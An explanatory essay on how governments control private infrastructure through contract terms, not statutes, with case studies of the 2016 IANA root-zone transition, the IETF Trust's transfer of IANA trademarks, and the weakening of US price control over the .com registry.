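# Government control of private infrastructure through contracts instead of statutes

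## How a contract gives a government control, and how that control ends

Governments usually control private companies by passing laws, but they can also do it through contracts. A government that buys satellite calls, funds a computer network or rents out land for a data centre can put conditions in the deal, and the company accepts them because it wants the revenue, the funding or the site. No legislature has to vote on the conditions. This method suits infrastructure especially well because a few firms often run a whole network, and officials can negotiate with each of them.

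In *Government by Contract* (2023), the barrister Sean Wilken gives two British examples. After the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, ministers relied mainly on a set of contract terms about repairing unsafe buildings, which property developers had to sign or be excluded from the market. On the railways, emergency agreements from the pandemic developed into the National Rail Contracts with private train operators. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman uses "regulation by contract" to describe how the US Department of Defense now sets the rules for military AI in separate deals with each vendor.

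### Ruling by command and ruling by wealth

A contract binds only the parties who signed it, and only for its term, whereas a statute binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it, until the legislature repeals it. A statute can require every cloud company to keep certain records, but a contract can require this only of companies that sell to the government. Officials can narrow this gap with a flow-down clause, a term that the supplier must also impose on its subcontractors. Wilken's rail contracts similarly let the transport department affect a train operator's dealings with the firms that supply its rolling stock.

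In *Legal Analysis of Economic Policy*, the legal scholar Terence Daintith (1982) described this contrast with two Latin terms. *Imperium* covers policies that rest on force or the threat of it, such as prohibitions, fines and taxes, and *dominium* covers policies that rest on the government's wealth, such as subsidies, grants and purchases. Britain developed different legal controls for each. By 1611 the courts had told James I that he could not restrict new building in London by proclamation, and after the constitutional settlement of 1689 the Crown needed Parliament's authority for almost any command. Parliament controlled spending for a separate reason, because it worried that kings would waste the taxes it had granted. Spending laws therefore fix amounts and purposes, but often leave ministers free to choose the terms they offer to a particular firm.

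That freedom lets a government do through its purchases what it would otherwise need a statute to do. Daintith's example is the British pay policy of 1975. The government was weak in Parliament, so it enforced its limits on wage rises by refusing contracts and grants to some firms and putting restrictive terms in those it awarded. Critics called this unconstitutional but had trouble naming the principle it broke. Daintith thought the unease arose because ministers were making decisions firm by firm, as a licensing authority does, under spending laws that nobody had designed for the purpose.

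He did not, however, think that command and wealth work on people in wholly different ways. Each changes what people stand to gain or lose by doing what the government wants. A company that faces a fine weighs the fine and the chance of getting caught against the profit from disobeying, and a company that might lose a contract makes a similar calculation. But when the government cancels a contract instead of fining the supplier, it also loses whatever it was buying.

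### Where the power to contract comes from

Neither the United States nor Britain requires a new statute for each government contract. The American rule goes back to *United States v. Tingey*, an 1831 Supreme Court case about a navy purser who had given the government a bond as security for the public money he handled. The bond covered more than Congress had prescribed. Justice Joseph Story wrote that the United States, as part of its sovereignty, can make contracts without express statutory authority if the proper department acts within its constitutional powers and no law forbids the contract. In modern terms, an agency may make contracts within its duties and the money Congress has appropriated.

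The government nevertheless lost. On the facts the court had to accept, the Secretary of the Navy had forced Deblois to sign by threatening to remove him from his post. Story held that an official cannot use his office to force someone to accept terms different from those in the statute, because that would supersede the law instead of executing it. The opinion therefore supports government by contract but also sets an early limit on it. Presidents who want to impose general conditions on contractors usually look for stronger legal authority in the Procurement Act, a 1949 statute on federal purchasing.

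In Britain, the common law, which judges develop through their decisions, treats the Crown as a legal person that can make contracts like any other. The lawyer David Allen Green (2021) concludes that, without procurement law, central government could in principle buy anything from anyone on any terms. The extent of the Crown's power is less clear. The Treasury told a House of Lords Constitution Committee inquiry that ministers can do anything a natural person can do unless legislation limits them. The inquiry's report, *The pre-emption of Parliament* (2013), rejected this as inaccurate because judicial review, human rights law, the existing rights of private persons and the rules on public money also restrict ministers.

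The courts accept that ministers can sign contracts, but have not settled how much policy ministers may pursue without a statute. In 2000 the Court of Appeal allowed the health secretary to keep a list, which no statute authorised, of people unsuitable to work with children, partly because a private person could have kept one. Eight years later Lord Justice Carnwath doubted that reasoning. He thought the power to contract was a means of carrying out the government's functions and did not help decide what those functions are. Lord Justice Richards, in the same case, distanced himself from those remarks.

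### Four instruments

The most familiar instrument is the procurement contract, through which a government buys goods or services for its own use. In the United States, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, contains standard clauses for these contracts. Under a cooperative agreement, an agency instead supports a private party's work and takes part in it. The agency attaches conditions to its support, so a recipient that no longer needs the support has little reason to accept new conditions.

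An other transaction agreement is an American arrangement outside most ordinary purchasing rules. Agencies like it because it is quick and flexible, but it has few default terms. Tillipman stresses that the limits on use and the procedure for disputes are largely whatever the parties negotiated. Outsiders who do not know which instrument the parties signed cannot tell whether a publicly announced promise is enforceable.

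A government that leases public land for a data centre has leverage that a customer lacks, because the tenant cannot move the data centre elsewhere. That leverage is limited, because a lease often runs for decades and a government that forgot to include a condition at the start generally has to wait or pay to add it later.

### Special rights and late remedies

A government buying under a procurement contract usually has rights that a private customer would struggle to obtain. One is an option to extend, under which the parties agree on a short first period and a series of later ones, and the government alone decides whether each later period begins. The supplier must perform if the government exercises the option and has no claim to an extension if it does not, so the government can leave at little cost on each option date. Many contracts also let the government order changes to the work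 without the supplier's consent, in return for an adjusted price. Under termination for convenience, the government can end the contract even if the supplier is not at fault. It then usually pays for work done and the costs of winding up, but not for the profit the supplier had expected.

The details are changing because the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, is replacing all of it. By 18 September 2026 it had issued eight of twelve planned sets of proposed rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), and virtually all agencies were already using interim texts. The proposals on termination deal with how the two sides settle accounts. For instance, the National Law Review's *FAR Council Launches "Revolutionary" Overhaul* (2026) reports that a supplier whose contract is terminated would have 60 days instead of 120 to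 submit its inventory schedules.

If a supplier breaks the contract, the government can withhold payment, terminate for default and claim the extra cost of buying elsewhere. It would often prefer specific performance, a court order that the supplier do what it promised, but American and English courts normally award money instead. Money is a poor substitute if no other supplier offers the service.

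The supplier is in a weaker position than the government. If it believes the government is breaching a FAR contract, it must typically keep performing while it brings a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. Tillipman notes that the claim may take months or years and usually results in monetary compensation. The Act does not cover other transaction agreements, under which the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. A supplier with a right to terminate can withdraw its product, but only after the use it objected to has happened.

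In Britain, the Constitution Committee counted judicial review among the restraints on ministers, but Wilken points out that courts treat decisions under a signed contract as private matters and will not review them. A supplier can argue that the contract contains an implied term against capricious decisions, but this argument fails where the contract gives the government an absolute right, because the government then has no discretion to abuse. Wilken sees some promise in competition law, because the Court of Appeal held in 2020 that Network Rail, the public owner of the tracks, was subject to it when imposing terms on other firms. However, he doubts that many companies will sue a customer they cannot replace.

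### A test of leverage

If remedies come late, mostly leverage keeps the parties to their promises in the meantime. The party that would lose less if the relationship ended has leverage, meaning it can get the other party to do what it wants. Here is an example with invented numbers.

Suppose a company runs a communications network and earns a profit of $100 million a year from a government contract. The contract bans it from serving certain foreign customers, which costs it $30 million a year in lost profit. Breaking the ban would risk $100 million a year to gain $30 million, so the company complies, but only if the government would really end the contract over a breach. Suppose a breach would do the government $60 million of harm a year, while switching to a worse service would cost it $20 million a year. The government would then lose less by ending the contract than by tolerating the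 breach, so its threat to do so is credible.

The condition holds when the supplier's cost of keeping it (*c*) is less than its loss if the government leaves (*L*), and the government's cost of doing without the service (*D*) is less than its cost of tolerating a breach (*B*). If the supplier is unsure whether the government would leave, it compares *c* with *p* × *L*, where *p* is its estimate of the probability that the government leaves. With the numbers above, it keeps the ban as long as it thinks the chance of losing the contract is higher than 30 per cent.

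| $ million a year | *c* | *L* | *B* | *D* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 30 | 100 | 60 | 20 | Supplier keeps the condition |
| Other customers want the capacity | 30 | 10 | 60 | 20 | Supplier breaks it and the government leaves |
| Government has no good alternative | 30 | 100 | 60 | 200 | Supplier breaks it and the government stays |

Growth in the supplier's commercial business weakens the government's control if other customers would take the capacity that the contract uses. In the table, they would replace $90 million of the $100 million in profit lost with the contract, so the company would risk only $10 million by breaking a condition that costs it $30 million. If the capacity would stand idle instead, the company would still lose the full $100 million, even if its other sales had grown tenfold. Growth can also make the condition more expensive. If the forbidden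 foreign market expands until the ban costs the company $150 million a year, the company will break the ban even though the government's business is worth as much as before.

Dependence makes it more expensive for the government to cancel the contract. Suppose the government closes its own network and the rival suppliers go out of business, so that doing without the service would cost it $200 million a year. It would then rather tolerate a breach than cancel. The company knows this, so it can break the condition even though it badly wants to keep the contract. The government still pays for the service and receives it, but can no longer enforce the condition.

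The test leaves out force, which a government can use and an ordinary customer cannot. British developers who refused the building-repair terms stood to lose more than a public customer, because the Building Safety Act let ministers create a scheme to bar them from future development. *L* was therefore close to the value of the whole business, and a statute backed the contract. A government that depends on a supplier may also use force. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that US commanders relied so heavily on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that officials would use "government powers" to keep it if the company tried to withdraw it.

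### How control ends

Control by contract can end because the term runs out, as it did in 2016 with the US government's contract for the internet's root directory. It can also end by amendment, since the parties who wrote a condition can rewrite it, often in private and without a vote. In March 2026, after a public backlash, the AI developer OpenAI announced new surveillance terms in its Pentagon agreement within days of the original deal. Those changes added a restriction, but the parties to a contract can remove one just as quickly.

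Sometimes the contract stays in force but the equipment it covers is retired. If the government's rights attach to particular satellites or cables, they may not extend to the next generation the supplier builds unless the contract also covers replacements. Dependence on the supplier can also end the government's control, and it is harder to spot because nothing in the contract has to change. The government still has the right to terminate, but it has come to rely on the service too much to use that right.

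The remaining route is a sale, but a federal statute, the Anti-Assignment Act, forbids a contractor to transfer a government contract. Suppose company A sells its satellites to company B and wants B to take over its government work. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Applicability of novation agreements*, the government may accept B as the new contractor, which is called novation, if that is in the government's interest and B has acquired all of A's assets or all those involved in performing the contract. Ordinarily, B assumes A's obligations, and A gives up its rights against the government under the contract and guarantees that B will perform.

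If the government refuses, A remains bound by the contract, and the government may terminate it for default if A fails to perform. Refusal does not undo the sale of the satellites, so the government may be left with a contractor that no longer owns them. In practice, its influence over the sale depends on how much B wants the government's business.

If B buys A's shares instead, A is still the contracting party, still controls the satellites and still performs the work. The contract has not passed to another legal person, so novation is normally unnecessary, although A and the government may want a formal agreement on issues raised by the new ownership. The law firm Freshfields lists other exceptions to the ban on transfers. The government can waive the ban, and courts have occasionally found a waiver without a formal novation. Transfers by operation of law are also exempt, under an exception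 that dates from a 1921 Supreme Court case. The FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025) included interim wording for the part of the regulation that contains the novation rules, but the ban itself is an act of Congress, so rewriting the regulation does not remove it.

A buyer can therefore usually gain control of a company's government contracts by purchasing its shares. A government that wants a veto must put a change-of-control clause in the contract or rely on another body of law. American security rules already require a foreign ownership review when a contractor needs access to classified information. In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed extending such reviews to unclassified contracts above $5 million. The proposal would generally exempt commercial products and services unless a senior official found a particular security risk, according to the law firm Bradley's *Unclassified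 Defense Contractors*. An ordinary purchase of commercial cloud or satellite service could well escape review as a result.

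## The internet's root directory: control that expired with the contract in 2016

From 1998 to 2016, the company that edited the internet's top-level directory needed written permission from the US Department of Commerce for every change. No statute gave the government authority over the system, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *The Future of Internet Governance* (2016). The department relied instead on two agreements, one with the company and one with the non-profit corporation that processed requests to change the directory. It gave up its power in 2016. It let the corporation's contract expire and planned to release the company from having to ask permission.

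### The directory and its keepers

Every device on the internet has a numerical address, and the domain name system translates memorable names into those numbers. For example, www.gao.gov translates to 161.203.16.77. If a user's computer has no recent record of the address, the search begins at one of 13 root servers, which gives the location of the .gov servers. Those servers then point to gao.gov.

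The root servers answer queries from the root zone file. It lists every top-level domain, such as .gov, .com or .ca, with the addresses of its servers and the organisation that runs it. In 2016 it covered more than 1,400 domains, and anyone could download a copy. If an editor deleted a country's entry, the sites under that country's domain would gradually become unreachable by name for most people.

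Maintaining this file is one of the IANA functions, a set of clerical jobs named after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. The others are allocating blocks of numerical addresses to five regional registries and keeping public lists of the codes that computers use to exchange data. The authority began as a team led by the computer scientist Jon Postel, who in 1972 had proposed "a czar (me ?)" to hand out the numbers. Postel worked under Defense Department research contracts at two Californian universities.

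The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit founded in September 1998, took over Postel's functions. Network Solutions edited the root file under a 1993 cooperative agreement with the National Science Foundation. Verisign took on that work when it bought Network Solutions in 2000.

Before 2016, if the organisation behind Canada's .ca domain replaced one of its servers, it would ask ICANN to update the entry. ICANN processed the request under its policies and forwarded it to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that held both agreements, with a copy to Verisign. NTIA checked that ICANN had followed its own procedures, without judging the merits of the change, and authorised Verisign to make it. Verisign then edited the file and put the new version on distribution servers for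 the root server operators to collect. The same steps applied to adding a new top-level domain or transferring a country's domain to a different organisation.

### How two agreements created a veto

The best account of where this power came from is a legal opinion by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to GAO's *Department of Commerce—Property Implications of Proposed Transition of U.S. Government Oversight* (2016), the National Science Foundation transferred its agreement with Network Solutions to the Commerce Department in September 1998. The following month, NTIA added Amendment 11, which required the company to request NTIA's "written direction" before making or rejecting any change to the root file.

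A former NTIA official told GAO that NTIA worried Network Solutions might try to take control of the root zone file. The amendment also helped the company, which could answer antitrust claims by pointing to the government's role. Network Solutions ran its .com business under the same agreement, so it had a lot to lose by refusing. The agreement also let NTIA seek specific performance, a court order to do what was promised, which courts usually don't grant in contract cases.

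The government took longer to put ICANN under a similar contract. In November 1998 the two signed a joint project agreement to design and test private management of the domain name system. In December the University of Southern California agreed to transfer the IANA functions to ICANN. Officials expected to complete the handover in 1999 or 2000, so they did not replace the university's contract. ICANN therefore worked for about 14 months without a formal contract for the functions. During that time, Amendment 11 gave the government much of the control that a contract would have provided. ICANN could process any request, but Network Solutions could not act on it until NTIA agreed.

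NTIA awarded ICANN its first contract on 9 February 2000 and further ones in 2001, 2003, 2006 and 2012. These were procurement contracts with standard clauses from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, and NTIA's *IANA Functions Contract* page lists 25 modifications to them. The government paid nothing under any of the five. ICANN could have charged users for the work with NTIA's approval, but had never done so by 2016. Its income came mainly from fees it collected from the operators of generic domains such as .com and from the firms that register names for customers.

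A customer that pays nothing can still have leverage if the supplier would lose something other than money when the contract ended. ICANN would have lost its place between the domain operators and the root file. Much of its authority over the firms that paid its fees depended on that place, so the loss could have been large.

The government's position was less secure than the wording of Amendment 11 suggests. Twelve organisations ran the root servers, and only some of them were US agencies. No law made the world's networks use this file. They used it because everyone else did, and a network that departed from the common standards risked losing contact with the rest. If NTIA had used its veto to punish a foreign country, some operators might have started getting their list elsewhere, and the veto would then have covered less of the internet.

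### How the United States used its position

According to the Congressional Research Service, NTIA never refused a change that ICANN sent it, and in this narrow sense its role was "strictly clerical and administrative." But officials could also influence ICANN before it sent a request, as the dispute over .xxx, a proposed domain for pornographic sites, shows.

ICANN's board voted in June 2005 to negotiate a contract with the applicant, ICM Registry. In August Michael Gallagher, then head of NTIA, wrote to ICANN's chairman that the department had received nearly 6,000 letters and emails expressing concern, and asked the board to allow more time for objections. The chair of the committee through which governments advise ICANN also asked for a delay. The board postponed its decision, then rejected the proposed contract in 2006 and again in 2007.

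ICM Registry challenged the rejection. In February 2010 an independent review panel found, by two votes to one, that ICANN had not applied a neutral, objective and fair policy. ICANN's board approved .xxx in March 2011 over the objections of several governments. NTIA said it was disappointed that ICANN had ignored the governments' advice, but authorised the new entry the following month.

Other governments also disliked the proposal, so it is hard to say how much the American letter mattered in 2005. Gallagher did not threaten to withhold approval, but ICANN's directors knew that the letter came from the one government that could stop the domain at the final step. By 2011 NTIA was plainly unwilling to use that power merely because it disagreed with the outcome. A refusal would have confirmed other countries' suspicions about American control and damaged the private system that the United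 States had promoted for more than a decade.

NTIA used its position more openly when the 2006 contract neared its end. It asked for public comments in February and June 2011 and invited bids in November. In March 2012 it cancelled the competition, saying that no bid had met the requirements requested by the global internet community, and extended ICANN's existing contract. It invited bids again in April and awarded the new contract to ICANN on 2 July.

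The new contract contained 18 tasks beyond the core functions, compared with eight in the 2003 and 2006 contracts combined. Some were routine, such as monthly progress reports. Others required ICANN to run a secure automated system for root changes, develop performance standards, set up a complaints process and write instructions for users. Many of these tasks came from companies, engineers and public-interest groups, which an earlier GAO review had found wanted ICANN to be more accountable. They had no contract of their own through which to demand this, so they used the U.S. government's.

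The episode also showed the limits of NTIA's leverage. NTIA could embarrass ICANN by rejecting its bid, but it had no other operator ready, so it kept ICANN in place while it reran the competition. That was enough to obtain better procedures, which were a small concession for ICANN compared with losing the functions. ICANN might have resisted a demand that threatened its independence, since it could see that NTIA had no short-term alternative.

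### The decision to let the contract expire

American officials had always described their role as temporary. In July 1997 President Bill Clinton directed the Commerce Secretary to support private management of domain names, and the 1998 agreements were supposed to achieve this within about two years. On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it would hand over its role if the "global multistakeholder community" could agree on a plan. The phrase covers the companies, engineers, governments, civil society groups and users who take part in running the internet.

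NTIA required the plan to have broad support, strengthen the existing private-led model, keep the system secure and stable, serve the customers of the IANA functions and preserve the internet's openness. NTIA said it would reject any plan that gave its role to governments or an intergovernmental organisation.

The contract's first period was due to end on 30 September 2015. The participants needed longer, so NTIA used its right to extend the contract to 30 September 2016. ICANN submitted a plan in March 2016, and NTIA approved it in June. In August, NTIA gave notice that it intended to let the contract expire unless a significant obstacle arose. It could have extended the contract on its own authority until September 2019.

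Opponents in Congress had no statute on the root file to defend or amend, so they turned to NTIA's budget. The Consolidated Appropriations Act for 2016 prohibited NTIA from spending appropriated funds to relinquish its responsibility for the IANA functions and the domain name system. The ban lasted through 30 September 2016, the last day of both the financial year and the contract. A House bill would have renewed the ban for 2017, but Congress did not enact the renewal in time. A spending ban is a poor way to keep a contract in force, because it lapses after a year unless Congress renews it, and the agency then needs to do very little to let the contract run out.

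Two days before the deadline, the attorneys general of Arizona, Oklahoma, Nevada and Texas sued, arguing among other things that the government was giving away public property without Congress's consent. Managing IP's *Domain name system transitions to private sector* reports that a federal judge in Texas rejected their challenge on the afternoon of 30 September and that the contract expired at midnight. The judge was ruling on an emergency request, so the property question never went to a full trial.

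### Did the government give away property?

The states based their argument on the Property Clause in Article IV of the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to dispose of property belonging to the United States. An official needs statutory authority, express or necessarily implied, to sell, lease or give away such property. No court had decided the question before, but Senator Ted Cruz and three other members of Congress had put it to GAO, which answered on 12 September 2016 that the handover was unlikely to violate the Constitution.

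GAO first examined whether the government held a patent, copyright, trade secret or trademark in the root file or the domain name system. It found no government patents, and thought the file could not qualify for one because it is only data. Paul Mockapetris, who led the system's design in the 1980s, told GAO that the contractors had considered patents and decided against them. The file could not be copyrighted because it is much like an alphabetical telephone directory, which the Supreme Court held in 1991 lacks the necessary originality. It could not be a trade secret because its value depends on everyone being able to read it. GAO found no trademark in it either.

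That left ordinary property law, under which an owner normally has the right to keep other people out. Nobody had that right over a file that anyone could copy. NTIA controlled changes to the official version, but GAO did not think this made NTIA the file's owner.

GAO could not be certain of this conclusion because it could not obtain the Defense Department contracts from the 1970s to the 1990s under which researchers had created the domain name system and the IANA functions. For the last contract, signed in 1995, it inferred the probable terms from the department's standard clauses and the university's proposal, which offered the government non-exclusive rights in the results. The earlier contracts might have had different terms. GAO therefore wrote that government ownership was "unlikely" but did not rule it out.

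Even the surviving contracts were unclear about what the government owned. The 2003, 2006 and 2012 versions stated that everything ICANN had to deliver became government property, but several standard clauses in them gave the government only rights to use data. NTIA read these provisions together to mean that it owned the paper copies and could use the information in them. GAO found that reading reasonable but suspected that NTIA was understating its rights.

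GAO did identify some things that the government owned, most of them minor. They included the InterNIC service mark, used for a public information site about domain names, and ten data cartridges and some ring binders that Network Solutions had delivered. The valuable item was the right to have ICANN and Verisign keep performing their agreements, which lasted until 30 September 2016 for ICANN and at least 30 November 2018 for Verisign. Courts treat a fixed right to have someone carry out a contract as property, so an official who waives it without authority gives away government property.

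This is why it mattered whether NTIA terminated ICANN's contract or let it expire. If NTIA cancelled the contract in August, it would give up the weeks of service still owed, which would count as disposing of property. Waiting until the end of September would avoid this, because ICANN would have done everything it had promised and NTIA would have nothing left to give up.

| Item | Government property? | Effect of the handover |
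|---|---|---|
| Root zone file and domain name system | Unlikely | No government property to dispose of |
| Service mark, reports and data cartridges | Yes | Government keeps them |
| Licences and rights to use data | Yes, if they exist | Government keeps them |
| ICANN's performance to 30 September 2016 | Yes | Complete when the contract expires |
| Verisign's performance to 30 November 2018 | Yes | Disposed of in part if NTIA ends the root duties early |

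NTIA's agreement with Verisign had more than two years to run, but the plan required NTIA to remove its own role in root changes from that agreement in 2016. NTIA therefore could not wait for the agreement to expire and had to show that it could lawfully give up a right early. GAO found the authority in two general statutes, which cover the Commerce Department's duty to promote trade and NTIA's duty to coordinate the executive branch's telecommunications activities. GAO also relied on the government's inherent power to contract, which Justice Story recognised in *Tingey*. An agency that can make a contract can also end it in the public interest, under an 1875 Supreme Court decision about steam engines, and both agreements contained termination for convenience clauses.

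Critics could fairly reply that such broad statutes would let an agency give away almost anything it had obtained by contract. But if those statutes were too vague to let NTIA give up its control over the root, they were arguably also too vague to let it acquire that control in 1998.

NTIA had an option to extend the contract until 2019 whether or not ICANN agreed, and that option had obvious value. GAO counted only the performance due by 30 September 2016 as property and did not discuss whether the unused option was property too. One could argue that it was not, because an agency that decides not to buy more services has not given anything away. That argument is convincing for routine purchases such as office supplies, but less so here, because the option was the government's last means of keeping a role it had held in some form for nearly 50 years.

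### The case for and against the handover

Supporters of the handover thought NTIA's approval added little, because NTIA never judged requests on their merits and never refused one. But the approval role gave one government a privileged position over a directory that the whole world used. In October 2013, a few months after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, the leaders of the main internet technical organisations called for a system in which all governments would participate equally. Supporters feared that if the United States kept its role, other countries would push harder to move the functions to a United Nations body. When the contract expired, the IANA Stewardship Transition Coordination Group, which had assembled the transition plan, welcomed the result as a way to keep the internet stable and open.

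Opponents thought that foreign governments would gain influence anyway once the United States left. They also valued the contract because it let NTIA move the functions elsewhere if ICANN became insolvent, stopped doing the work properly or fell under the control of a single interest. In their view, it hardly mattered that NTIA approved every routine change, because the contract was there for emergencies, and years without one did not show that it was useless.

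The two sides were partly talking about different powers. Supporters were right that the veto over individual changes had become a formality, and the .xxx case suggests that using it would have had serious consequences for NTIA. The power to put the whole job out to tender was more useful. NTIA used it in 2012, and ICANN accepted new duties as a result. Any replacement therefore had to reproduce the threat of losing the work, and much of the argument over the plan was about whether it could.

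The United States also kept more power than critics of the handover sometimes implied. The plan left ICANN in California, subject to American law, and Congress can still legislate. GAO took no position on whether the handover was wise, but suggested that Congress might wish to act if it wanted direct American oversight to continue. Legislation would require a majority in both houses and a public decision to regulate a global resource by law, neither of which NTIA had needed while it had a contract.

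### What replaced American approval

ICANN's side now sends individual changes directly to Verisign, and no outside body took over approving them. The process runs under an agreement between ICANN and Verisign that replaced the root provisions of Verisign's agreement with NTIA.

For domain names, ICANN took NTIA's place as the customer. It set up an affiliate, now called Public Technical Identifiers, and contracted with it to do the work that ICANN had done before. A committee of customers monitors the affiliate's performance, and people from across the internet community periodically review the arrangement more broadly. ICANN's board approved four recommendations from the latest review in September 2025, according to ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)*, and a planning group gave all four the highest priority the following January.

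The weakness is that ICANN now controls the supplier it is supposed to supervise. A review can start a process for moving the work to another supplier, but ICANN's own board has a vote in it. To compensate, the 2016 reforms gave community bodies inside ICANN new powers, such as removing directors and rejecting budgets. These bodies can put heavy pressure on ICANN, but they have to agree among themselves first, whereas NTIA could cancel a competition on its own.

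The arrangement for numerical addresses is closer to the old contract. The five regional registries are separate organisations that buy the service from ICANN under an agreement with defined service levels. As direct customers with their own staff and income, they have the motive and the means to complain. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, kept its existing agreement with ICANN for the lists of protocol codes.

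### A promise about the IANA name

If any of these customers left ICANN, the new operator would need the IANA trademarks and web addresses that people already use. ICANN owned these in 2016 and could have made a change of operator slow and confusing if it had kept them. The plan therefore required ICANN to transfer them to a body independent of whoever performed the IANA functions. The IETF Trust, which held the IETF's copyrights and trademarks, agreed to look after the IANA assets for all three groups of customers (IETF Trust, *IANA Intellectual Property*). Its trustees approved the agreements on 22 September 2016 (IETF Trust, 2016).

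One clause prohibited the Trust from transferring the IANA property without prior written approval from the Community Coordination Group, a nine-member committee representing the customers. The Trust later decided to become a Delaware corporation, partly so that its directors could get insurance. In July 2024 its chair, Glenn Deen, told the group that the Trust had already transferred the IANA trademarks to the new corporation in a batch with others. The trustees had reviewed the agreements earlier but overlooked the clause. *IETF Trust Restructuring & Transfer of IANA Intellectual Property* (Greg Shatan, 2024) quotes the message in which Deen apologised and asked for approval after the fact.

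The corporation then licensed the trademarks back to the Trust (IETF Trust, *Draft IETF 121 Trust slides plenary*, 2024). Approval took much longer. In December 2025 Russ Housley, a co-chair of the group, proposed a letter that would consent to the transfer, keep the 2016 agreements in force and express displeasure with the process (in a thread forwarded by Christopher Wilkinson, *Amended IPMC Bylaws are in Effect*, 2025). Wilkinson, also a member, asked for more time and later abstained. Shatan, another co-chair, did not object to the letter and was glad to have the group's disappointment on record.

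In February 2026 the parties circulated five novation agreements to put the corporation in the Trust's place. Two months later Olivier Crépin-Leblond, writing in a personal capacity, sent ICANN's chair a complaint titled *IANA Intellectual Property* (2026). It alleged that the coordination group had never held a proper first meeting or adopted rules of procedure in its ten years, and that one person had signed the licence back to the Trust for both sides. Crépin-Leblond asked for an independent investigation and for the parties to set the new agreements aside. ICANN's correspondence log showed no reply by mid-July.

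These are allegations, and in one respect they overstate the contract. Crépin-Leblond quoted the clause as a ban on transfers outside the formal dispute process, but the text in Deen's message allows a transfer with the group's written approval, which the group may not unreasonably withhold. The practical harm also looks small. The same organisations that chose the Trust's trustees now choose the corporation's directors, and ICANN has not regained the trademarks. In *Update to Recognize the IETF IPMC as the IETF Trust Successor*, a draft dated 30 November, Deen (2026) states that the Trust's intellectual property rights now belong to the corporation, but does not mention the IANA trademarks separately.

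The breach is still instructive because nobody disputes its basic facts. The 2016 agreements gave the Trust 60 days after notice to fix a breach, followed by consultation and mediation, and could ultimately require it to surrender the property. According to Crépin-Leblond, nobody used this process. The group had little reason to, since its members mostly supported the move and would have gained nothing from a fight with the Trust. The US government had insisted on an acceptable plan before it left, but it was not a party to these agreements and had kept no right to enforce them.

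## The .com registry: price control weakened by amendment

When NTIA released Verisign from its root duties in 2016, their cooperative agreement stayed in force because it also covered the .com registry, the master list of every name ending in .com. It still applies but gives NTIA much less control than it did in 2012, when Verisign needed written approval for any rise in .com prices. In 2018 the two sides agreed that Verisign could seek rises of up to 7 per cent in four of every six years without NTIA's approval.

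### Two agreements and one price

People buy .com names from retailers called registrars, which pay Verisign an annual wholesale fee for each name. ICANN's *COM Registry Agreement* (2024) makes Verisign the only operator of .com and caps that fee. Verisign's cooperative agreement with NTIA restricts how Verisign may change the registry agreement. For example, Verisign would need NTIA's written approval before it and ICANN could replace the present cap with one of $20.

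NTIA's role matters because ICANN has little bargaining power over price. The registry agreement renews at the end of each term unless an arbitrator or court finds Verisign in fundamental breach and Verisign then disobeys the ruling. ICANN therefore cannot threaten to give .com to a cheaper operator. It also cannot limit the fee through its ordinary policy-making process, because the agreement excludes prices from that process. The owners of .com names have no rights under the agreement.

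The government pays Verisign nothing under the cooperative agreement. Until 2018 its leverage came from the possibility that Verisign would lose .com.

### What the government could refuse

In March 2006 ICANN sent the Commerce Department a new registry agreement, which it had negotiated with Verisign to settle a lawsuit. The agreement would let Verisign raise the fee by up to 7 per cent in four of its six years, according to TMCnet's *U.S. gives Verisign Another Six Years of .Com Registration Exclusivity* (2006). The department reviewed the agreement for nearly nine months and consulted the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers. It then approved the agreement, but obtained stronger rights over future prices.

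Those rights are in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Amendment No. Thirty (30) to Cooperative Agreement*. Verisign could not renew or replace the registry agreement without the department's written approval, and that approval depended partly on whether prices were reasonable. The department could reject amendments to the price terms "in its sole discretion", and could ask a federal court for specific performance if Verisign broke those terms. If the department refused a renewal, it could open a competition to run .com, according to its *Department of Commerce Approval of the .com Registry Agreement* (2006).

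Verisign had some protection, since it could expect a renewal if it met the public-interest test. But a refusal could have cost it the .com business, so it had good reason to make concessions when a renewal came up.

The U.S. Department of Commerce made a large change in 2012. *Amendment 32* (2012), signed a day before the cooperative agreement was due to expire, approved another six years but capped the fee at $7.85. The registry agreement still contained a right to certain increases, but Verisign promised not to use it unless the department first agreed in writing that an increase would serve the public interest. Verisign could also ask the department to remove the cap, but only by showing that competition was enough to hold the price down. In NTIA's *Department of Commerce Approves Verisign-ICANN .com Registry Renewal Agreement* (2012), the agency's head, Lawrence Strickling, welcomed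 the end of automatic price increases.

The fee stayed at $7.85 for almost nine years. In 2016 ICANN and Verisign fixed it at that level in the registry agreement until 30 November 2024, according to the Internet Commerce Association's *ICANN Board Extends DotCom Price Freeze Through 2024*. The U.S. Department of Commerce approved the extension, but its *Amendment 34* reserved the right to conduct a public interest review before the end of November 2018.

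### What the government gave up in 2018

The review produced the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Amendment Thirty-Five (35)* (2018), which took effect on 26 October 2018. It lifted the freeze by letting Verisign and ICANN agree, without further approval, to price rises of up to 7 per cent in each of the last four years of every six-year period.

The less conspicuous changes did more lasting damage to NTIA's position. The parties deleted the "sole discretion" wording, so NTIA now has to act reasonably when Verisign asks to change any of a few listed terms, including the price cap and the ban on Verisign acting as a .com registrar. NTIA no longer approves renewals of the registry agreement unless Verisign wants to change a listed term. The parties also deleted the clause that would have exposed .com to competition if the department refused a renewal.

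Before 2018, the department alone could extend the cooperative agreement. Now it renews automatically for six-year terms unless NTIA gives notice, and neither side can amend it without the other's written consent. If NTIA lets it end, Verisign may keep running .com under an agreement with ICANN. NTIA can still go to court to enforce the terms on the list, but the price term is now far more favorable to Verisign.

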